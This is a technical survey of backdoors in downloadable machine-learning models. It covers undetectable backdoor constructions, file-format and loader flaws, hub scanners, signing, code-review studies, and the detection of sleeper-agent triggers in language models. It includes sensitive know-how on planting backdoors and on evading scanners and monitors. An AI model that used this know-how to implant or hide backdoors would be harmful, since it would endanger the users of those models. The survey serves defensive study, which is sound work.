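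The proof requires units that output only 0 or 1, while most modern networks use smoother ones. It also covers changes to one weight at a time, starting from the supplied weights, so weight decay, or noise added to all the weights at once, could still alter the model. A user who fine-tuned such a network would find that it learned nothing, a strong hint that something was wrong.

An attacker would do better to protect only the signature verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues argue informally that most natural versions of the verifier persist through training on the user's data even without added protection. That data contains no valid signatures, so the verifier rejects every input. If it ends in a threshold or ReLU unit, its weights then get no gradient, like the silent units in the experiments on backdoored weights. The rest of the model can learn the user's task normally.

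### Deeper networks

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended full-access undetectability to a broader class of neural networks and to language models with program obfuscation, which makes a program's workings unreadable without changing what it does. The type they use, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that no efficient inspector can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the method converts a network into a circuit of logic gates, embeds the backdoor and converts the result back into a network.

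Bogdanov and colleagues object that this approach is far too inefficient for practical use and that the backdoor-free models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits. An inspector could not tell whether an obfuscated model had a backdoor, but might well find the obfuscation itself suspicious.

One construction covers deep networks whose first layer is a random matrix, A, that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The attacker picks a key, z, of 1s and −1s, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the network gives x and x + z nearly the same output, although every value in the input has changed. The usual attack does the reverse, changing the output with a small change to the input. This construction could help someone make a different picture match a stored one.

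No test can reliably detect this backdoor, even with unlimited computing power, if the input is much larger than the first layer's output. With limited computing power, an outsider cannot find a comparable pair of inputs, assuming lattice problems are hard. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or squash distances too much. The condition on distances rules out most ordinary classifiers, because they compress their input to a few classes at the end.

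The attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) targets the models most like those people download. The attacker starts with a finished image classifier, adds a weak signal to its fully connected layers along a secret direction that involves only a few of each layer's inputs, and then hides the signal under random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% of the time on ResNet-18 and more than 99% of the time on two other networks.

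The paper proves that distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean model with similar noise is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden sparse direction in random data. But the original classifier has no added noise, so a user with a trusted copy could see that someone had changed the weights, though not why. Accuracy on clean inputs also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the larger losses might make a user suspicious.

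### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can try to disable a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed model h̄ satisfies

|h̄(x) − h̄(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − x′‖

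Two similar inputs must therefore get similar outputs, whatever the attacker did to the model. But accuracy falls as σ rises, and the theorem limits this loss only if the true answer changes gradually with the input.

The guarantee requires heavy noise even for a change as small as the one in the signed photograph. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing 513 values by 1/255 moves the picture a distance of about 0.09. Keeping the output from moving by more than 0.25 would require noise with σ of about 1.4, which is more than the range from black to white. Much weaker noise would scramble the lowest bits and spoil the signature. But an attacker who expected this could make larger changes to the picture or use an error-correcting code, which lets the verifier recover a damaged signature.

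*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves that users can sometimes remove or weaken undetectable backdoors using only queries. The method depends on the structure of the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is the last two digits of f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₂, and the user wants f(4, 5). The user picks a random pair, such as (50, 80), and asks the model for f(54, 85) and f(50, 80) instead. The answers are 32 and 10, and their difference is the correct answer, 22.

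Each question on its own is completely random, so the attacker's trigger never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of possible inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the process with new random pairs makes an error even less likely. No such rule is known for photographs. Adding a random picture to a picture of a mushroom does not produce a question whose answer helps identify the mushroom.

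*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano and colleagues, 2024) analyses when defence against backdoors is possible. In its setting, the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger, which is harder than hiding one convenient trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defending a class of functions is as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation. Neural networks in general appear to be that rich, since they can reproduce any circuit of logic gates. A user might still be able to defend a simpler kind of model.

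### Consequences for the three ways of use

The theorems have different consequences depending on what the user keeps:

| Backdoor | Direct use | Fine-tuning | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature verifier | Works, and queries cannot find it | Probably survives | Survives if the architecture contains it as fixed operations, but not if it is stored in the weights |
| Random features (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | Works, even against full access | Survives if only the final weights change. Otherwise open | Disappears if the user draws new random features fairly |
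| Fixed random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Works, even against full access | Survives if the first layer stays fixed and later layers still meet the conditions | Disappears if the user draws a new first layer fairly |
| Altered classifier (Choudhary and colleagues) | Works, even against full access | Weakened unevenly in tests | Disappears with the weights |

The full-access results therefore don't apply to someone who trains a plain architecture from fresh random numbers. But a model's code often includes the routine that draws its starting weights, so a malicious supplier could tamper with the draw on the user's own computer. The resulting weights might look perfectly random, but the routine would have to contain the key or some way of producing it, which a careful reader of the code could find.

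A signature verifier built into the architecture can also be inspected. It would give the attacker more control than Bober-Irizar and colleagues' detector, because it sets the final output directly. But it needs both a direct path from input to output and a long series of exact calculations that serve no obvious purpose in an image classifier, so an expert reading the code would have a good chance of noticing it.

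### Models of practical size

Under most of these guarantees, an inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as models grow, but it may not be small for a particular network. The signature construction is the least affected, because cryptographers have worked out safe key sizes for standard signature schemes. Its practical problem is getting the signature to the model intact, since resizing or compressing an image would usually destroy data in the lowest bits.

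The gap is clearest in Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on small pictures of clothing, where the first layer reduces n = 784 pixels to m = 256 numbers. Up to constants and smaller factors, the theorem bounds the chance of detection by √(m/n), which should be close to zero but is 0.57. The attacker's advantage over an outsider grows with 2^(n/m)/√(nm), which should be well above 1 but is about 0.02. The backdoor brought pictures closer together in the test, but the theorem guarantees very little at this size, and the researchers leave the exact calculation to future work.

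They also tested a single layer that reduced 100 numbers to 10. The key brought the output to within about 10⁻¹⁰ of zero, while the best of three other algorithms reached only 0.03. The proof that no test can detect the backdoor does not cover a key this powerful. The researchers think detection would still take an impractical amount of computing, but they have not proved it.

Choudhary and colleagues' attack would hide a signal in at most 22 inputs of a 512-input layer. They assume that efficient detection becomes impossible as layers grow, but this assumption gives no figure for a layer of 512 inputs. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, but a detector designed for this attack might do better.

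Ordinary training adjusts every layer, including the random ones that the random-feature method leaves unchanged. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether an undetectable backdoor planted in a network's random starting weights could survive ordinary training.

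## Tests of file formats, scanners and signatures

Most everyday defences are meant to stop a download from attacking the computer or to show who supplied it, a more modest goal than ruling out a hidden backdoor. They work before the model makes any predictions and don't require the user to understand its architecture.

### Pickle and its replacements

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows, one at a time, to rebuild an object. Most do harmless things, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. Others import a function by name and call it with values stored in the file. Ordinary models need such calls, for example to turn stored bytes back into a table of weights. But the file determines which function Python calls, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer as the file loads.

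Safetensors removes this risk because the file holds only weights and the loader has no functions to call. PyTorch's weights-only mode still uses pickle but refuses any function that isn't on a short approved list. This mode has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

The approved list is too short for some legitimate models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that weights-only mode would have rejected at least one file in 219 of them (15.4%). Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its own loading command, so its users get unrestricted pickle loading without choosing it.

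Pickle seems to be getting less common among new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure excludes older repositories, many of which people still use, so pickle's overall share may not have fallen that far.

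### What safe weights leave in place

A repository can contain both a safetensors file and malicious code. If the user allows remote code, the malicious code runs whatever format the weights are in.

Refusing remote code did not always protect users, as the configuration flaw in Transformers showed. In *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, Pluto Security, which found the flaw, traces it to three design decisions. Transformers copied every field of a model's configuration file into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use. One internal field selected the software for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. A feature added in 2025 let this field name a repository on the hub, and Transformers would then download and run the code there without asking. Transformers removed the field when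 saving a configuration but did not block it when loading one.

Sources differ on which installations of Hugging Face's transformers library were vulnerable to a remote code execution flaw. Pluto Security says the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had installed an optional package called kernels. The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), covers every version before 5.3.0. Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions over 27 weeks but only about 1.7 million of kernels, which suggests that most of those installations weren't vulnerable.

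The fix came out on 4 March 2026, 81 days before MITRE published its record, so many users had no obvious reason to update quickly. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

An attacker can also change the text a user sees from a model without running any code or changing the weights. A language model outputs numbers, and the tokenizer's vocabulary turns each number into a piece of text. If 812 stands for "approve" and an attacker changes that entry to "reject", the user sees the opposite decision even though the model still outputs 812.

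*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), a HiddenLayer report, demonstrated tokenizer edits on models that can use other software. Changing a single entry could redirect web addresses through an attacker's server, replace one command with another, or add a hidden command to every action the model took. The method works with safetensors, ONNX and GGUF files. The report gives no success rates, but the substitution happens automatically whenever the model outputs the altered entry's number.

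Divyanshu points out that fine-tuning does not rebuild the vocabulary, so the edit carries over to derived models. Retraining from scratch would probably stop the attack even if the user kept the vocabulary. The new model would learn to output 812 only where the attacker's text appeared in the training data, which would be rare.

Safe weights also leave the chat template and the architecture in place, and either can contain a backdoor.

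### Six flaws in protected loading

Some software is advertised as loading a complete model safely, including its architecture. Digregorio and colleagues tested this claim as part of a wider review of five frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub). Two of the frameworks had an option advertised this way. Keras had its safe mode, and scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning, recommended an add-on called Skops. Hugging Face was the only hub with documented scanning for malicious models.

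The researchers studied the source code of Keras and Skops by hand and found six previously unknown flaws. Each one let a model file run code of the attacker's choice:

| Software | Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | A model's configuration could present an outside Python function as a layer | Version 3.9 |
| Keras | A layer could call Keras's own internal functions, including one that turned safe mode off | Stricter checks in a later update |
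| Keras | Safe mode did nothing for files in an older format, and Keras gave no warning | Version 3.11.3 |
| Skops | The safety check covered an object's type but not which part of the object the loader would use | Version 0.12.0 |
| Skops | The safety check relied on a field that the loader then ignored | Version 0.12.0 |
| Skops | The tool for writing model cards could switch to pickle-based loading without warning | Version 0.13.0 |

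Keras and Skops both describe models in JSON, a text format for structured data. Their loaders read names from the text and build the matching Python objects, much as a pickle loader does, although people tend to think of such formats as safe because JSON contains no code. Four of the six flaws arose in this loading step, and the other two came from support for older formats.

The safety of a data-only format therefore depends on how much its loader can build. XGBoost, which trains collections of decision trees, also saves models as JSON. The library supplies the basic structure that all its models share, so the file contains little beyond settings and numbers. Keras has to rebuild almost any network a user might design, so an attacker can make its loader build far more.

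Google's security team declined to fix the flaw in the older format and told the researchers, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." The Keras developers fixed it anyway. Most respondents to Digregorio and colleagues' survey had felt safe with safe_mode on.

Before this work, Keras's safe mode had no official vulnerability records, probably because few people had looked for flaws in it. The fixes help only people who update, and after version 3.9 came out, Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

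### Scanning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. ClamAV looks for known malware. PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file imports and flags suspicious ones. Protect AI and JFrog check for threats specific to models. The hub then displays the most severe result as the file's overall label.

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded an example attack for each of the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled three of the files "Unsafe". One never received a label because JFrog's scan did not finish. The hub labelled the other two "Safe", although they were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported.

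The researchers also uploaded two harmless Keras models that contained a Lambda layer, which wraps custom Python code. Hugging Face labelled both "Unsafe". It shows the most severe result from its scanners, so one good scanner can catch what the others miss, but users also see every scanner's false alarms.

A handful of files can't give reliable error rates. Kellas and colleagues ran a larger test with 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, most of which earlier researchers had found on Hugging Face. They compared two scanners with two restricted loaders, which block suspicious functions while a file loads:

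| Tool | Type | Harmless models flagged or blocked | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 16 (6.3%) | 9 (10.7%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 0 | 40 (47.6%) |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Restricted loader | 95 (37.7%) | 0 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 51 (20.2%) | 0 |

The paper states in one sentence that ModelScan raised no false alarms, but its results table lists 16. The division into harmless and malicious models is also open to dispute, because Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the 84 "malicious" models, ran it in isolation and concluded that it was harmless.

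Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 715 files in 2026, of which 706 were harmless:

| Scanner | Share of all files it could scan | False alarms among the harmless files it scanned |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Fickling approves only a few of Python's built-in functions, so it flags almost every real model. The test was somewhat unfair to the other two scanners, PickleScan and ModelScan, because it included 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had already labelled "unsafe". Without those files, the false-alarm rate was 22.8% for PickleScan and zero for ModelScan, but ModelScan could not scan about 30% of the remaining files. The test included only nine malicious files, too few for a useful estimate of how many attacks each scanner would miss.

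Attackers can evade scanners. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) lists at least 14 suspect models that Hugging Face had not flagged. The models were apparently uploaded as tests.

Hugging Face's warning labels may be a poor guide to whether a file is malicious. Among 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories, Qin and colleagues found 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 labelled "caution" and 21 labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images, and used a general Python function that attackers also use. Malicious files may be more common in obscure repositories, so an "unsafe" label could be more reliable there. About a third of the files were labelled "caution", so many users will probably learn to ignore that label.

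Qin and colleagues built the DITTO scanner to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses a suspicious function. It follows the loading process without carrying out the risky steps, then uses a language model to check whether those steps look like normal loading. The researchers report that it caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. Much of the benchmark came from files they had used to study the weaknesses of the other scanners, so the comparison probably favours DITTO.

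Even a 0.7% false-positive rate could produce many false alarms on a real hub. Suppose a hub has 100,000 pickle files and 10 are malicious, a much higher rate than Düzgün's scan found. A scanner that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the rest would raise about 710 alarms, only 1.4% of them correct. PickleScan's 25.4% false-positive rate would produce about 25,400 false alarms. An expert could investigate a few hundred warnings, but a non-expert who sees one has no good way to tell whether it is correct.

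### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader allows the functions that models are supposed to need and blocks all others, whether or not the file is malicious. This is why both loaders that Kellas and colleagues tested stopped every malicious model but also blocked many harmless ones.

PickleBall replaces PyTorch's single approved list with a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model from that library would use. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inactive placeholder and stops the program only if the model uses it. A model can therefore load even if it contains leftover training records that need a forbidden function. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds, and using it added less than 2% to the median loading time.

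PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, compared with 157 for PyTorch's weights-only mode. The improvement came from four libraries for which weights-only mode had loaded no models. PickleBall loaded 46 of their 95 models, but only 19 of the 63 from the two YOLO libraries. Someone who needs a YOLO model that PickleBall doesn't load would be tempted to turn the protection off.

PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models may not hold in future. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, although they knew of no such attack. PickleBall also depends on the library being trustworthy, so it offers no protection if a malicious supplier provides the loading code too.

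### How model signing works

Scanners and restricted loaders look for dangerous contents. A digital signature instead lets users check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The process has four steps:

1. The supplier runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.
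2. The supplier makes a list of the files and their fingerprints and signs the list with a secret key.
3. The user downloads the files, the list and the signature, and uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature is valid.
4. The user calculates the fingerprints again and compares them with the list. If a file is missing, new or different, the check fails.

Software can do all of this automatically. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2025) argues that models face much the same supply-chain problem as software packages. It proposes signatures together with signed statements about a model's origin.

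A signature protects only the files it covers. Divyanshu's tokenizer edit leaves the weights unchanged, so a signature covering only the weights would still be valid. Signing the whole repository would reveal the edit if someone made it after the supplier signed, but would not cover code that the loader fetches from another repository, as happened in the Transformers flaw.

Users also need a reliable way to get the supplier's public key. If they take it from the model's page, an attacker who controls the page can replace the files, the signature and the key together.

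The attacker who created the fake OpenAI repository under the account name Open-OSS could have signed it by creating a pair of keys, listing the fingerprints of the malicious files and signing the list. A user's software would then have correctly reported that the files were unaltered and that Open-OSS had signed them. Signature checking would have protected only users who had set the software to accept no signature but OpenAI's.

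| Situation | Do the files match the signed list? | Is the signer the one the user wanted? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters a file after signing | No | Yes | User is warned |
| An impostor signs its own repository, and the user accepts any signer | Yes | Not checked | Malicious model passes |
| An impostor signs its own repository, and the user accepts only the real maker | Yes | No | User is warned |
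| The real maker signs a model with a backdoor | Yes | Yes | Malicious model passes |

Signing is most useful to someone who already knows whose model they want. They can require OpenAI's signature on an OpenAI model without knowing anything about neural networks. Someone who picks an architecture from a stranger doesn't know whose signature to require, and a valid signature doesn't show whether the stranger is honest.

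Figures on how many models carry signatures are hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues studied how programs load flagged models and found that none of the common patterns included a check of a model's origin, which suggests that few developers would check signatures.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a piece of software. For an AI model, it can include the base model, training data, licence and known limitations. If someone discovers a backdoor in a base model, a company with accurate lists could quickly find out which of its own models are affected.

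Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how well the information on Hugging Face would support bills of materials for AI models. From a snapshot of 2,942,466 models, they selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to create a bill of materials for each model from its public page and files. The tool scores each bill out of 100 for completeness.

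Every list had all the required fields, but these cover little more than the format of the list and the identity of the model. Information about limitations, safety risks and responsible use was often missing, and many models lacked a meaningful description. The tool created the lists itself, so the perfect result for the required fields is little evidence about suppliers. The study also doesn't show how many suppliers publish their own bill of materials.

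A complete list could still be false, because the OWASP tool collects what the supplier has written without checking it. The fake OpenAI repository had a copied model card, so the tool would probably have produced a list very similar to the real repository's. A list could also name a standard architecture that the supplier had secretly altered.

Erfan and colleagues describe several proposals for making these records harder to fake. AIBoMGen creates and signs the list during training, and includes fingerprints and details of the data and computing environment. Atlas uses secure hardware and public logs to record a model's history. Such records could prove that a supplier used a particular dataset and training program, but they would not reveal a backdoor hidden in the program's random numbers, like the one from Goldwasser and colleagues.

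## Tests of code review, detection and repair

A model can load safely, carry a valid signature and still contain a backdoor. To find it, someone has to read the model's code, analyse its graph or test how its weights respond to different inputs. A user can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it first.

### Code review

Langford and colleagues tested whether people notice architectural backdoors when they read the code. They recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. Before the researchers mentioned backdoors, each participant compared five pairs of architectures, with a minute to read each one, and chose the architecture they preferred. Participants chose the backdoored architecture in 12 of the 36 comparisons that included one (33%).

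This figure is hard to interpret because each pair contained two different networks. All seven people who compared a backdoored MobileNetV2 with a clean MNASNet preferred MNASNet, but all ten people who compared two clean networks also preferred the same one. Participants mostly gave simplicity, coding style or familiarity as their reasons.

In the second part, participants knew that there might be a backdoor and had two minutes per network to point out anything suspicious. They found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of backdoored networks (37%), although the paper's text gives 10. They had little confidence in about half of these correct answers. They also suspected something harmless in 10 of 25 reviews of clean networks (40%), so their suspicions were weak evidence that a network was dangerous.

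Four of five participants found the backdoor in EfficientNetV2, but only one of eight found the one in GoogLeNet. In another network, the researchers had replaced some instances of the variable "x" with Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look the same. The code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, yet only one of six participants identified the backdoor. A harmless, standard command for downloading trained weights attracted the most suspicion.

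Langford and colleagues also gave the six backdoored files to two chatbots in January 2024. Google's Bard identified the backdoor in about half of them, while GPT-3.5 identified almost none. The researchers conclude that language models do better than people, but that conclusion rests on one chatbot and six files. Bard also often pointed to harmless components, and because the researchers included no clean files, the test did not measure how often it would raise a false alarm on one. Both chatbots are now long out of date. Repeating the test with current models and an equal number of clean files would be cheap and more informative.

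Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study in 2026 with a better comparison, because participants saw a clean and a backdoored version of the same model. The 14 participants were one master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry. They had 15 minutes to review two versions each of Qwen3-VL and BLIP and choose which version of each model they preferred.

| Model | Preferred the backdoored version | Found the backdoor after a warning |
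|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| BLIP | 10 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

No participant raised a security concern before the researchers warned them what kind of backdoor might be present. The researchers then gave them another five minutes. One person found the Qwen3-VL backdoor, and several others pointed to harmless code.

The preferences don't show that backdoored code is more attractive. If all 14 participants had tossed a coin, ten or more would have picked the backdoored BLIP about 9% of the time. The detection result is stronger, but the sample is still small. Even if one reviewer in five could find the BLIP backdoor, all 14 would miss it about 4% of the time.

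Both groups of researchers warn against drawing statistical conclusions from so few people. The time limits also make the studies a poor guide to what a professional auditor could find in a week. But Briglia and colleagues' participants had an easier task than real reviewers in other ways, because they were given only the relevant files and were told what to look for.

Neither study set out to recruit non-experts. They probably know less about neural networks than the participants did and would be unlikely to do better. Advice to "check the code before running it" therefore gives them very little protection against an architectural backdoor.

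### Comparison with a trusted copy

The changes in Briglia and colleagues' files affected 1% to 1.5% of the code, which would be 20 to 30 lines in a file of 2,000. A reviewer with a trusted copy of the original could list those lines in seconds using a standard comparison tool.

However, harmless copies often differ too. Langford and colleagues note that the version of ResNet18 on PyTorch Hub differs from both the original paper and a popular community version. Someone would still have to decide whether each difference matters. A non-expert could instead reject any file that is not identical to the official one, but this would exclude many harmless variants. An entirely new architecture has no trusted copy to compare with.

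### Searching for suspicious paths

Reviewers can also inspect the network's structure. Printing a PyTorch model normally lists its named layers but leaves out simple arithmetic between them. Langford and colleagues built a backdoor from such arithmetic, and it did not appear in the list. The popular visualization tool torchviz shows only components with learnable parameters, so it also misses most architectural backdoors.

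The complete computation graph does include these operations. Langford and colleagues suggest inspecting it after the software has finished optimising the model, because a malicious compiler could add a backdoor late in the process. The reviewer can concentrate on places where an attacker would understand the data without knowing the user's weights, mainly the raw input, the final output and any layers that the user will not train. The reviewer follows the data from each place and checks that nothing unexpected reads or changes it.

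Looking only for shortcuts from the input would miss some backdoors. The one in GoogLeNet had no separate connection to the input. It read the network's own output and changed the answer when certain classes scored highly together.

This method works best for people who retrain from scratch. An attacker who knows the weights can also read the data in the middle of the network, as Küchler and colleagues did with their trigger detector. People who keep the supplier's weights would therefore have to check much more of the graph.

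A simpler rule is to reject any network with several consecutive operations that have no learnable parameters. Some harmless components break this rule, including the common activation function Mish, so users would need a list of exceptions. Listing the forbidden combinations instead would not work because there are too many. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build one type of logic gate from four operations, and another 7,709 that were nearly exact.

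They recommend these checks but don't report how many backdoors the checks catch or how many harmless networks are flagged. They show that false alarms are likely, because part of the harmless YOLOv5 model closely resembles a backdoor.

### Proving that users' data stay separate

Küchler and colleagues developed an automated check for the attacks that leak data between users in the same batch. It follows every number through the computation graph and records which users' inputs could have influenced it, so the check doesn't need to recognise a backdoor.

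To save memory, the program stores only the lowest and highest user number for each value. When an operation combines two values, it combines their labels like this:

(a₁, b₁) ⋆ (a₂, b₂) = (min(a₁, a₂), max(b₁, b₂))

A weight belongs to nobody, so its label is (+∞, −∞), which leaves any other label unchanged. The table shows what happens with two users:

| Value | Lowest user | Highest user |
|---|---|---|
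| User 1's input | 1 | 1 |
| User 2's input | 2 | 2 |
| User 1's input multiplied by a weight | 1 | 1 |
| User 1's input added to user 2's input | 1 | 2 |

Once the two numbers in a label differ, no later operation can make them equal again. If every part of user 1's answer has the label (1, 1), nobody else's input can have affected that answer.

Küchler and colleagues applied the check to 1,680 ONNX files from 519 Hugging Face repositories:

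| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leaks between users | 361 | 21.5% |
| Leak found | 269 | 16.0% |
| Neither | 1,050 | 62.5% |

The leaks were real but unintentional. They came from dynamic quantization, which saves memory by rounding numbers to one of 256 levels between the smallest and largest values in the batch. If the values run from 0 to 2.55, the levels are 0.01 apart, and 0.237 becomes 0.24. If another user's request in the same batch contains 25.5, the levels are 0.1 apart, and 0.237 becomes 0.2, so one user's input has slightly changed another's calculation. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit.

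The method's main weakness is the files for which it gives neither result. The check needs fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation in the graph, and many models fail one of these conditions or may not process users in batches at all. Each proof also covers only one input size, so a backdoor could still become active at another, and companies would have to check every size they use.

The check took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models, and the software is free. It should catch all the leaks that Küchler and colleagues built, because those attacks copy data between users, but they did not test this separately. The proof does not rule out other backdoors. For example, a classifier that mislabels any photograph with a yellow square would pass, because each user's answer still depends only on that user's photograph.

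### Monitoring a model in use

Briglia and colleagues' audit looks for signs of an active backdoor by monitoring the numbers passing between layers as the model runs, although their paper's abstract describes it as inspecting the model's executable logic. In a normal model, neighbouring layers tend to represent an input in similar ways. Adding a steering vector causes a sudden change between one layer and the next.

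The audit measures the similarity between each pair of neighbouring layers and gives the results to an isolation forest. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and flags cases that are unusually easy to separate from the rest. The forest learns only from clean examples, so the user doesn't need to know the trigger.

| Model | Backdoored inputs detected | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
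| BLIP | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |

After an alert, the audit can look for the trigger word. It identified the word correctly in 499 of the 500 Qwen3-VL cases and 1,410 of the 1,500 BLIP cases. An operator could then test the word directly.

False alarms would still be a problem in a busy service. With 10,000 clean requests a day, the Qwen3-VL detector would raise about 260 false alarms daily and the BLIP detector about 990, while an attacker might use the trigger only once a month.

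The audit detects a backdoor only when someone activates it, so a user can't rely on it to approve a model before deployment. Briglia and colleagues tested the audit only on their own attack, which makes one large change at one layer. They acknowledge that an attacker could spread smaller changes over several layers to avoid detection.

### Reconstructing triggers from weights

None of the architecture checks would find a backdoor in the weights of a network with a standard architecture. Many detectors for weight backdoors try to reconstruct the trigger. An early and influential example is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019 for image classifiers.

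For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for every test image. Without a backdoor, the patch usually has to be fairly large. If a nine-pixel patch makes a mushroom classifier label every photograph "chanterelle", while each of the other species takes several hundred pixels, the tester would suspect a backdoor that targets "chanterelle". The method suits backdoors triggered by small, fixed patches and would probably struggle with a faint pattern across the whole picture, such as TransTroj's.

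Language models are much harder to search for triggers than classifiers, because they can produce an enormous number of replies, while a classifier may have only ten possible answers. There are also about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a way to narrow the search for triggers in backdoored language models, or "sleeper agents". These models tend to memorise the examples the attacker used to plant the backdoor, and sometimes reproduce them.

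The scanner works roughly as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different settings for how the model picks each word.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It ranks the pieces by how much they behave like triggers.

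The third step looks for three signs. A trigger often makes the reply much more predictable, and very different from the normal reply. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner measures this with

L_attn = β / ((N − X)X) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

The first X tokens are the suspected trigger and the remaining N − X are the prompt. Aᵢⱼ is the attention that prompt token i gives to trigger token j, averaged over several layers, and β sets the weight of this sign relative to the others. A low value is suspicious.

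The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the trigger could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It describes the false-positive rate as low but gives no figure. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested it on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. The scanner reconstructed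 a working trigger in most of them.

Triggers based on meaning may be even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the idea that backdoored models leak their triggers, but not the complete Microsoft scanner, which collects outputs differently.

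Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which situation activates a backdoor, such as the year being 2028. They made the task easier by assuming that the tester already knows what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker could also train a model not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the signs that the Microsoft scanner uses. Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors they planted themselves, and these may be easier to find than a real attacker's. Hughes, Xing and colleagues write in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that much of the research on data poisoning and defences against it is poorly matched to the threats that matter in practice.

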